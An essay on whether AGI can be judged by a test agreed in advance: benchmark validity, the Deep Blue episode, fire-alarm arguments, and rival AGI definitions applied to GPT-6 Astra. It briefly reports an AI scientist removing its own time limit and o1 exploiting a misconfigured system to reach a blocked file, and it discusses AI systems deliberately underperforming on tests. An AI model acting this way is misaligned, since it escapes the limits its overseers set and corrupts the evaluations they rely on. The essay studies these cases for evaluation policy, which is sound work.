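# Agreeing on a test of general AI capability in advance, and acting when it is passed

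## Benchmarks, pass marks and what a pass can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Long before the term existed, scientists and philosophers proposed tests that would show that a machine was intelligent. The best known is the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in typed conversation. Another was beating the world chess champion. When a machine passed such a test, people usually concluded that the test was poor and looked for a harder one.

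One proposal for breaking this habit is to choose a single test in advance, state exactly what result would count as a pass, and say what somebody will do if a machine passes. Whether that can work depends partly on how AI tests are built and what their scores can show.

### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A yardstick is any proposed measure of how capable AI is, such as a benchmark, a chess match, a contract clause or a legal threshold.

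Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models and divided each into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. Their worked example is GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, which gives the model a point only if its answer agrees with the stored one. The claim is what the benchmark's makers, or a company reporting its model's score, conclude about mathematical reasoning from the percentage of correct answers.

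Exact-match scoring is easy to apply and leaves little room for argument, and 81.3 percent of the benchmarks in the review used it at least in part. It suits questions with one short, known answer. For essays and other open-ended work, benchmark makers use human raters or another language model to judge the answers. Even simple scoring can go wrong. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a rigid output format, so a correct answer could be marked wrong because of its format.

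Benchmark makers also have to decide which tasks to publish. Publishing tasks lets anyone repeat the test and find its mistakes. But published tasks end up on the internet, where developers collect training text, so a later model may have seen the answers. Many makers therefore publish some tasks for practice and keep others private for the official score, so outsiders cannot check the quality of the private tasks.

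A score of 90 percent means little unless we know how people score on the same tasks. A human baseline is the score of a described group of people on those tasks under stated conditions. The description matters because hurried crowd workers will set a very different baseline from specialists with plenty of time. Only 32.4 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human comparison.

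The score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that sets its memory, tools and number of attempts during the test. A model that may run code and try five times is taking a different test from one that must answer immediately, even if the questions are identical.

A system can also pass by chance. Suppose the pass mark is 85 percent and a system gets 86 of 100 questions right. The standard error on that result is about 3.5 points, so the system could easily fail on another hundred questions of the same kind. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks in the review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Omitting them is tolerable in a research paper, but much less so when something important depends on a single point.

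Benchmarks also become less useful as they saturate, meaning that the best systems score near the maximum and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

### Comparing, certifying and triggering

People use test results to compare systems, to certify that a system has some property, and to trigger an action. Each use requires different things of a test, so a test that suits one may not suit another.

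In an ordinary driving test, an examiner sits beside the candidate for about forty minutes and counts faults. A pass certifies only that the candidate can drive safely enough in normal traffic, and it requires the authority to issue a licence. The test is nearly useless for comparing drivers. A haulage firm with twenty licensed applicants learns nothing from the fact that all twenty passed. Lap times on a racing circuit rank drivers to the hundredth of a second, but no sensible authority would issue licences based on them.

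Koyejo draws a related distinction for AI in *Compass and certificate*: a benchmark can be a good compass, pointing towards the better system, without being a certificate that the system is ready for use. The essay's main evidence is a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points across the models, but their ranking hardly changed. The old scores were therefore still useful for picking the best model, even though they overstated how accurate it would be on the new photographs. Koyejo does not claim that rankings always hold up, because they can also change when some developers train for a particular test more than others do.

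A team that misreads a comparison during development wastes its own training run, but if it misreads a certificate, Koyejo points out, the harm usually falls on users who had no part in the measurement. Regulators are in the hardest position because they often cannot test a system privately before they decide, and companies have a reason to optimise for whatever number the rule contains. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

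A trigger is a pass mark with a stated action attached. It should be treated separately from comparison and certification because a test can certify a property well without anyone having promised to act on a pass, and a government can attach a drastic action to a test that measures the wrong thing. How much a test's errors matter also depends on the action. A false alarm is a pass by a system without the property, and a missed alarm is a failure by a system that has it. A test with frequent false alarms may still be worth using if the action is minor, such as a second round of testing, but probably not if the action is to halt a company's main product.

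How often such errors occur depends largely on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The driving test is valid largely because of background facts about people. An adult who drives well for forty minutes will usually also brake when a ball rolls into the road, although the examiner never checks this. A machine that had only memorised the local test routes might drive them perfectly and still hit a child running after the ball. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell likewise says that a machine with a given score on a bar exam or school test cannot necessarily do what a person with that score can do.

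A benchmark's questions can limit what a high score shows. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest that policymakers ask what someone claims, what they actually tested, and whether the two match. They show that even GPQA, a respected science benchmark, is often used to support inflated claims about reasoning.

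A mismatch of this kind is a good reason to distrust a pass, but it is also a convenient excuse for moving the goalposts. Moving the goalposts means raising or replacing a standard because someone has met it, without a reason that would have counted beforehand. The licensing authority would be doing this if it turned away a passing candidate because real drivers can handle ice, when nobody had ever mentioned ice. It would not be doing this if it turned away a candidate who had an instructor whispering through an earpiece, because everyone would have accepted that reason in advance.

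### Chess before and after Deep Blue

The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine does it, and chess is the standard example. A quip usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet.

Ensmenger (2011) recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that educated people had long regarded chess as one of the highest uses of the intellect, and that early computer scientists adopted that view. Claude Shannon observed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that people generally think skilful play requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or "to further restrict our concept of" it. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, went further, claiming that whoever devised a successful chess machine would "seem to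 have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter, a scholar of mind and computing, predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. In a passage quoted in Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he wrote that programs able to do so would be "programs of general intelligence" that might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry.

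In February 1996, Deep Blue, a machine IBM built only for chess, won its first game against the world champion Garry Kasparov but lost the match. In TIME's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov described that game as his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. According to Friedel's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026), this was the first time a machine had beaten a world champion in standard tournament play.

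The retreat had started a year earlier, after a single lost game. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," Hofstadter said in 1996, in a New York Times report that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now placed music and literature above chess. In the same report, the philosopher John Searle thought the achievement was no more important than a pocket calculator's. Simon held to his position and called what Deep Blue did thinking. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what the new arbitrary measure would be, and suggested a computer that plays the board game go or fills in a tax form without triggering an audit.

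Kasparov's opinion of Deep Blue changed a great deal. Two weeks after losing to it, he wrote in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* that it had shown "a very human sense of danger". In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010), he wrote that it had been intelligent only "the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent". His defeat is a reason to read both judgments with some care.

The people who changed their minds had learned something. Hofstadter had in effect predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Once Deep Blue won, one had to call it generally intelligent or give up that claim, and the machine's limits showed that the claim was wrong. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second but, as Davis noted between the two matches, could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" As a test of general intelligence, chess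 had produced a false positive, which became clear only after a machine had won.

Other arguments against Deep Blue were worse. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, written just after the rematch, agreed that the machine was too narrow to count as intelligent, since it could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the argument, made by many commentators, that it merely searched "blindly" through moves. He replied that any real explanation of intelligence will have to break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, in brains as much as in computers. To deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess, he wrote, is like denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. (Hofstadter had used the same image the year before to argue that the machine had bypassed thinking.) A machine could overcome the objection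 about narrowness by passing a broader test, but the objection about calculation would disqualify every computer whatever its score.

Some people who withheld the word "intelligent" had reasons other than protecting human pride. IBM stated on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, called this inaccurate because the program's core method, searching through possible moves and roughly scoring each position, is a classic AI technique. He suspected that IBM avoided the term for marketing reasons, since it had a bad name after decades of broken promises, including one of a computer chess champion within ten years. He added that successful branches of the field tended to drop the label, so it stayed with AI's failures and newest projects.

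The same episode helped popularize the term AGI. Mitchell recalls that the term caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues had become too absorbed in single tasks such as games, with Deep Blue as the prime example. The name of the goal came to include the word "general" after a narrow machine had met the old standard.

Chess still works as a way to compare players. The best programs now play at about 3600 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results, according to Friedel. No human plays at that level. But chess stopped being accepted as proof of intelligence at about the time a machine passed the test. Shannon, Simon and Hofstadter had tied a machine's win to a conclusion about the mind, but none of them had made it a trigger for action by a laboratory or a government.

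Any replacement raises two questions. Can people who disagree about machine intelligence agree beforehand on a test, including the harness, the pass mark and the objections they will waive? And if a machine passes, will those who promised to act on the result do so?

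## The argument for choosing one test in advance and acting on it

The case for fixing a test beforehand has five steps:

1. People may need to act on highly capable AI before they agree on what it is.
2. Once a machine has passed a test, people's interests and their familiarity with the machine distort how they judge the result.
3. People who commit themselves before the result have less room for this.
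4. One test gives everybody the same reference point, whereas several tests let each side pick the one that suits it.
5. An imperfect test can still be worth acting on.

If all of this is right, governments, AI companies and their critics should agree on one test in advance and act when an AI passes it. The steps in this argument come from different people, some of whom reject its conclusion. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that we cannot wait for agreement, but also that no test could produce it.

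### Acting before people agree

Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley ran in 1968. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three never reported it, even when it made them cough. In later versions, a student alone responded 75 percent of the time, while a student with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to look calm while checking on the others, and sees only other people looking calm.

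He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. He could not remember any alarm that had turned out to be for a real fire. People leave anyway because everyone can hear the alarm and knows that everyone else can hear it, so nobody looks foolish for getting up. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. There would be plenty of signs that it was coming, but people would always be able to argue about what they meant.

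Yudkowsky also did not expect experts to settle the argument. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky grants that people had also called flight decades away when it really was, but argues that it felt equally distant to them in both cases. He concluded that work on AI safety should start at once.

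Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that fire alarms do not work like this even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rang, and the people sitting with actors still stayed in their seats. She thinks concern normally grows through accumulating evidence, discussion and a few people who risk embarrassment by speaking early. One of her examples is ozone depletion, where a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have led to national bans on the chemicals responsible. Another is recombinant DNA, where a handful of worried scientists started the debate that led to the Asilomar conference. She knew of no moment in either case when everyone suddenly felt free to worry.

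If Grace is right, we can manage without an alarm. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, a copy of her essay on the forum LessWrong, answered that alarms are rare because they are expensive to set up, and that it is still bad not to have one. Grace herself wrote that, for AI, the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". She and Yudkowsky both fear that people will react too slowly, but they disagree about how much a single public signal would matter.

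### How a result looks afterwards

Scott Alexander discussed two incidents in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024). Sakana, a Japanese startup, had built an "AI scientist" that wrote research papers under a time limit. When the AI ran out of time, it edited its own code to remove the limit. In the other incident, OpenAI was testing the model it released as o1 and asked it to break into a protected file, but had set up the test wrongly, so the file was out of reach. The model found a misconfigured part of the computer and used it to create a new environment that contained the file.

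Both incidents have dull explanations. Sakana's coding tool worked by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix, so removing the time limit was an obvious answer. OpenAI had told a model to hack and then left a system unsecured. But Alexander wrote that in 2010 people would have named this behaviour as the mark of a dangerous AI. He suspected that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it", and that people would dismiss every future warning sign in the same way.

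He offered three explanations for why people discount tests that machines have passed, and accepted all of them. Intelligence may be easier to imitate than anyone expected. People may be too vain to credit a machine with it. And intelligence may consist of unintelligent steps, so that it looks like a trick to anyone who can see them. In *Toward Better AI Milestones*, the software engineer Steve Newman likewise thinks that people stop crediting a machine with thought once they can see how its program works.

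AI companies also gain financially if customers and regulators stay calm. *There is no IQ for AI*, a forum post, accuses them of getting the public used to each new system so that nothing ever seems out of the ordinary. Its example is the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers who did not want AI to replace them, which would have sounded absurd five years earlier. The post gives little evidence that the companies do this on purpose.

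Still, people are often right to discount a pass. Alexander concedes that nobody should have announced that intelligence was solved when ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, "treated" its first patient. Yudkowsky explains why early passes are especially suspect. Suppose researchers propose twenty tests, believe that each requires general intelligence, and are wrong about three. Narrow machines will pass those three first. Early passes will therefore tend to come from the tests whose difficulty people most overestimated, and we learn as much about the test as about the machine. He thought this was true of Deep Blue and less true of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game go, because AlphaGo's makers had used more general methods. Making that comparison required looking at how the two programs worked.

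This weakens the case for ignoring everything people say after a result, but people can still write down many of the good objections beforehand. Newman does so for one of his proposed tests, in which an AI must produce a new theorem, scientific discovery or engineering design. He rules out results that a journal would publish only because an AI wrote them, and results from special-purpose systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He had in mind a book by a program called Racter, published in 1984. As he notes, the book attracted interest only because of its author. Anyone who had promised to act on "the first book by a computer" would have had to act when it was published.

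### Promising beforehand

Grace describes how a promise might make it easier to act on a warning. Suppose someone smells smoke and tells the others that he is not too worried, but that he will go outside if the alarm rings. Saying this hardly makes him look frightened, and when the alarm does ring, he can leave because he said he would. Acting is even easier for people who write safety rules. They are far from any fire, so nobody suspects them of panic, and the staff who later clear the building are only following the rules.

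Grace doubts that personal promises explain much about real fire alarms. But she stresses that alarms exist because people built them and taught each other what to do when they ring, and that AI has no alarm because nobody has built one. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay similarly suggested choosing a "semi-arbitrary" advance and training people to respond to it, much as schools hold fire drills. Grace points out that when an authority sets off an alarm, there is no reason to expect it to judge the real risk better than anyone else, and this approach has the same weakness.

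Yudkowsky makes the harsher objection that an institution that handles a problem badly now will not suddenly handle it well when a signal arrives. He also distrusts promises to act later. In the early days of his own institute, people who had planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. This is only an anecdote, but most people will recognise the behaviour, and a promise to act after some future test could easily become a respectable excuse for not acting.

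He objects, though, to waiting for an alarm that nobody has specified. He says that if aliens were due in thirty years, people who meant to do nothing yet should at least have a schedule of what to do and when. A trigger with a named test, action and responsible person is such a schedule. It can still fail if the responsible person breaks their word, so a good deal depends on what they would lose by doing so. AI developers' safety frameworks contain promises of this sort.

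Experts may also struggle to name a test at all. At a conference where well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 or 90 percent on the Winograd schemas, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was between 50 and 60 percent, and within months a paper reported up to 70 percent.

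Yudkowsky told this story to show that the panel had little basis for its confidence, and it suggests that any pass mark they agreed on might have been poor. But he also noticed that the question made them think about what they could predict, which general talk about AGI had not done. Agreeing on a test would have the same benefit if the wording was exact. The wording made a large difference in a 2017 survey of AI researchers that he cites. Respondents who were asked when machines would be able to take over all occupations gave a combined forecast of even odds within 121 years. Others, asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, gave even odds within 44 years.

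### What happens once a result matters

Suppose someone tests AI systems on unfamiliar video games. While nobody cares about the score, a system that does well has probably learned the games quickly, and it may learn other things quickly too. Then the test becomes famous, and a developer trains its next system on thousands of similar games. The score goes up, but the system is no better at learning anything else. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the score stopped being a good sign of the ability to learn once people tried to raise it directly.

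A test that worked well for ranking systems may stop working once a penalty depends on it. When a pass brings prestige, developers have a reason to raise the score, which makes false alarms more common. But if a company must halt a product that passes, it has a reason to keep the score down, and more capable systems go undetected.

The forecasting platform Metaculus said it was considering a partial remedy, an annual event where it would test the most general AI systems available on new tasks each year, which it would keep from developers until the day. One commenter hoped the event could serve as a "legible fire alarm". People would agree in advance on how to choose and score the tasks, without knowing the tasks themselves. They would have to trust whoever chose the tasks, and the test might be easier to pass in some years than in others. Metaculus also wanted a graded measure of generality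 rather than a yes-or-no verdict, so anyone who wanted a trigger for action would still have to choose a threshold.

Keeping a test secret has limits as well. In a 2026 podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research institute Epoch AI, suggested keeping two hidden benchmarks, one of boring temporary office work and one of video games, and watching whether AI systems improved on both at once. Improvement on both would be a sign of general ability. But he added that a laboratory might have bought training material that happened to resemble one of the benchmarks, since it is hard to think of tasks that nobody else has thought of.

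A commenter under *There is no IQ for AI* listed six ways in which capability thresholds could fail:

- Nobody builds good enough benchmarks.
- No useful threshold is left between current AI and AI that could take over.
- Abilities arrive in jumps, so that systems cross all the important thresholds at once.
- AI systems deliberately underperform, and nobody notices.
- Testers do not get the best out of a system.
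- Systems cross the lines and people move the goalposts.

The commenter thought each of these problems could be overcome or was reasonably unlikely, and disclosed that their research relied heavily on such tests. The comment gives no reasons, and two of the problems look serious for a test meant to trigger action. When a system underperforms on purpose, or testers give it poor instructions and too few tools, the result looks exactly like a failure from lack of ability.

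Weak testing is easier to fix in advance than deliberate underperformance. The rules can specify the harness, the amount of extra training and the number of attempts, and can require that the testing be done by a team that gains from finding a high score. But a pass mark does not reveal deliberate underperformance, so where a pass carries a penalty, people should treat a failure as weaker evidence than a pass.

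### One test or several

Metaculus also hoped that its event would be a focal point, so that people arguing about AGI would at least be arguing about the same results. To see why this could matter, suppose we have ten independent tests. Each one wrongly passes 5 percent of systems that lack general intelligence and correctly passes 80 percent of systems that have it.

An enthusiast who treats any pass as proof will often be fooled. A system without general intelligence has a 95 percent chance of failing each test, so its chance of failing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, and it passes at least one about 40 percent of the time. A sceptic who demands all ten passes will wrongly reject a system with general intelligence about 89 percent of the time, because a system with an 80 percent chance of passing each test has only a 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, chance of passing them all.

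| Rule for acting | False alarms among systems without the property | Detections among systems with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one chosen test | 5% | 80% |
| Pass any of ten | 40% | over 99.9% |
| Pass all ten | almost none | 11% |
| Pass at least three of ten | 1% | over 99.9% |

The last row shows, however, that agreeing beforehand to act on three passes out of ten works better than a single test on both measures, so the calculation does not prove that one test is best. The problem arises when each side chooses its own rule after seeing the scores. A single test is easier to explain and leaves fewer details to dispute, but a set of tests with a fixed counting rule would also give people a common reference point.

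These figures assume that the tests are independent, meaning that passing one makes passing another no more likely, both among systems that have the property and among those that lack it. Real benchmarks are unlikely to be independent, because many of them test similar things and developers train on similar material. If the ten tests always gave the same result, they would provide no more evidence than one. A related problem may affect two well-known measures, Epoch's index of combined benchmark scores and the evaluation group METR's estimate of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Both showed progress speeding up in 2024, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that a shared flaw in measurement might explain this, since people design benchmarks around the models available at the time.

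The calculation also assumes that the error rates are known. An authority can check a driving test against accident records, but a test for AGI has no similar check because there is no collection of machines that everyone accepts as generally intelligent.

Some researchers doubt that any set of questions could test general AI capability. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the world. It has rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They argue that any dataset is likewise finite, specific and tied to a context. A benchmark that measured general ability would have tasks chosen systematically or from a theory of that ability, but benchmark makers mostly used whatever was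 easily available. The paper sets AGI aside and deals with supposedly general tests of vision and language, but its argument should apply more strongly to AGI, which is broader than either.

Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, and a test can work as a trigger without covering every ability. Like the driving test, it only needs success on a few tasks to usually carry over to others. Whether it does depends on how well the AI systems generalise, which Burnham calls the "magic ingredient" behind any test of AGI. He says one could combine many benchmarks into a mega-benchmark, but it would need a great many tasks and cost a great deal. His colleague Tom Adamczewski would rather drop the term AGI and test the particular abilities that matter most, because AI could change the economy enormously before it can do everything people can.

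Adamczewski also warns that a test can mislead. He says that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that answered half the questions on the science benchmark GPQA to affect the economy much more than such systems did. Burnham replied that a good score shows only that a system can do tasks like those in the benchmark, and that people should choose tasks they care about for their own sake.

Newman tried to follow advice of that kind. He wanted tests that are clear and easy to judge, that indicate a real effect on the economy and society, that measure the thing of interest directly, and that nobody can pass by a fluke or a trick. One candidate, drawn from real work, was the share of open requests for fixes and improvements in public software projects that an AI could handle. But people would use AI to handle the requests it could, leaving open only those it could not. The score would stay near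 zero however good AI became. Newman calls such tests "self-polluting". Of his candidates, only acing the Putnam mathematics exam and doing the laundry in a stranger's house seemed to meet every condition, and a machine could do either and still be useless at most jobs.

### When an imperfect test is good enough

All these tests will sometimes be wrong, so people need to know how sure they should be before acting. Let C be the loss from acting when there was no need, and L the loss from failing to act when there was. Correct decisions count as zero loss.

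| | Action needed | Action not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability, after the test result, that action is needed. If we act, we waste C with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If we do nothing, the expected cost is pL. Acting is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L).

If L is nine times C, we should act whenever p is above 10 percent. At 15 percent, acting would be right even though it would usually turn out to be unnecessary. People leave buildings for fire alarms that are nearly always false because standing outside for ten minutes is so much less bad than burning to death.

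The rule assumes that we have only two options, that we can't wait for more evidence, and that we can put C and L on the same scale. It also assumes that the action works. If it prevents only half the harm, acting reduces our loss by only half of L, and the threshold rises from 10 to about 18 percent. The rule also treats the decision as a single event, although each false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next. Grace had to leave an Oxford dormitory for so many fire alarms in quick succession that by the last one she was fairly unconcerned.

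The rule also helps answer Yudkowsky's complaint about waiting. If L is enormous and the action requires little sacrifice, the probability may already be over the threshold, and then waiting for a test is a mistake. This may well be true of safety research. A test is useful for actions that require too much sacrifice for us to take today but that we would take after a pass, such as stopping the sale of a product.

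People will also disagree about how large C and L are. A company that halts its main product bears most of C, while much of L may fall on everyone else. If the company counts only its own share of the harm, and that share equals C, it will wait until the probability is above 50 percent. A regulator who counts all the harm and puts it at nine times C will want to act once the probability is above 10 percent. The two could accept the same test, result and probability and still disagree about what to do, unless they had agreed on the action beforehand.

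## Rival definitions of general intelligence and their different verdicts

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most powerful model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

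Several definitions of general intelligence could serve as the test. Astra is a good case for finding out whether people could agree on one, because it is very capable and outsiders have examined it closely. For each definition we need to know what it measures, what counts as a pass, and whether anyone has published a result for Astra.

### The claim and the replies

Brockman once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment but now thinks it came in bits and pieces, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. He also called it a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted by the technology writer Siegler). Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

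Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make that claim, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). Marcus also complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

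Huang had accepted a definition in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think it's now." In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI,'* Kahn (2026) points out that Huang, in the same interview, put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. His September post did not mention the billion-dollar company. OpenAI also had something to gain, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public (The Next Web, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*). None of this shows that Huang or Brockman was wrong, but it is a good reason to want a test they did not choose.

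Marcus wrote that several reports suggested Astra was "a genuine advance", in a passage that a forum user, gleem, quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*. In 2023 he had defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence that is about as resourceful and reliable as a person's, or more so. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two researchers who had helped bring the term into use, accepted that definition. Marcus says in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that other people have moved their goalposts since then and he has not. But his definition has no pass mark, so two careful people could disagree about whether Astra meets it.

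To make the idea more concrete, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed tasks such as explaining what happens in a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus also drew up a list with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage that is supposed to describe what a well-educated adult can do. Roytburg reports that it includes writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do.

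Other researchers doubted that any test would settle the matter. One told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Another said that, on the public evidence, Astra had not achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. But without such a definition, we could not say whether Astra had achieved AGI or not.

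### Doing most of the work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify how to measure "most", how much supervision the system may have, or whether it must be cheaper than a person. The choice of measure could change the verdict. A system that is useless in the few occupations that employ the most people could pass if we count kinds of job but fail if we count hours or wages.

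TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI left GDPval, its own benchmark for economically valuable work, out of Astra's launch materials. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran its own version of GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. Astra ranked markedly lower on it than its predecessor had, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The ranking only compares models with each other, so it doesn't show whether either outperforms people.

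OpenAI published some scores on office work. Astra got 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out multi-step workflows. We can't convert these percentages into a share of the economy's work, and nobody appears to have published a result that would show whether Astra meets the charter's definition.

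The economist Basil Halperin suggests looking at financial markets instead. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. He told Roytburg that Astra's release hardly moved them. A developer would find this measure very hard to game, but it reflects investors' expectations about AI, which may be as wrong as anyone else's.

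Marcus's more basic objection to the charter is that companies could replace each job with a separate narrow system, which would transform the economy without any of the systems being general. The objection is serious if we want to know whether an AI is generally intelligent, but not if we want to know when to help people who lose their jobs.

### Matching people's abilities

Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has said more casually that an AGI can do the "kinds of cognitive things" that most people can. Kahn asks which things and which people Legg means.

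Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", from 2023, answers the second question with a scale that rates how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. It treats autonomy separately. The performance levels, from lowest to highest, are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and a system that reaches this level across a wide range of tasks is what most people had meant by AGI. DeepMind's researchers rated the leading language models of the time as "Emerging AGI". They described what a set of benchmarks for the scale should look like but did not supply one, and Astra seems to have no published rating.

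In March 2026, Legg and other DeepMind researchers proposed a more detailed framework. It covers ten faculties, including perception, memory, attention and social cognition. To count as AGI, a system must match the median person on all ten, based on a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The full test did not yet exist, and DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where existing tests were weakest. Astra has no published result under this framework either.

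Most adults would fail this test, which requires matching the median adult on all ten faculties. Half of all adults are below the median on any one faculty, so at most half could reach it on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one adult in a thousand would (0.5^10). The real share would be larger, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A machine could therefore fall short of AGI on this definition while being more capable overall than most of the people it was compared with.

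Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a different comparison group in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They take ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, test each with tasks adapted from human tests, and weight each at 10 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent. Both did well on tasks that draw on knowledge and very badly at storing new long-term memories. Of the models with published scores, GPT-5 is the most closely related to Astra.

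A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory would score 90 percent overall, although a person who could not form new memories would be unable to hold most jobs. Requiring an average of 90 percent is therefore much weaker than requiring 90 percent on each ability. Anyone using this score as a trigger would have to choose between the two beforehand.

### Learning something new

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills on tasks it was not prepared for. He thinks tests of what a system can already do measure the wrong thing. By his definition, a student who solves a new kind of puzzle after two examples shows more intelligence than one who needs two thousand, even if both end up with the same marks.

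This is the only one of these definitions for which we have results for Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, the newest of Chollet's benchmarks, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that let it keep its own reasoning between moves. But the benchmark has no pass mark for AGI. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, said when the benchmark was released that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, and repeated this after Astra's result.

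In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which returns to the idea of a human judge. The judge designs an experience that lasts several days, such as training someone to work in a call centre and then having them take calls, with feedback along the way. The test subject is either an AI or a skilled professional, and has a computer with internet access and software such as a browser and Zoom. The AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

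Ng keeps the task secret until the test because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any fixed set of questions. A judge who can ask for anything can also look for weaknesses that no benchmark covers. Ng would be happy to see every system fail, since that would reduce the hype around AGI and the risk of an investment bubble.

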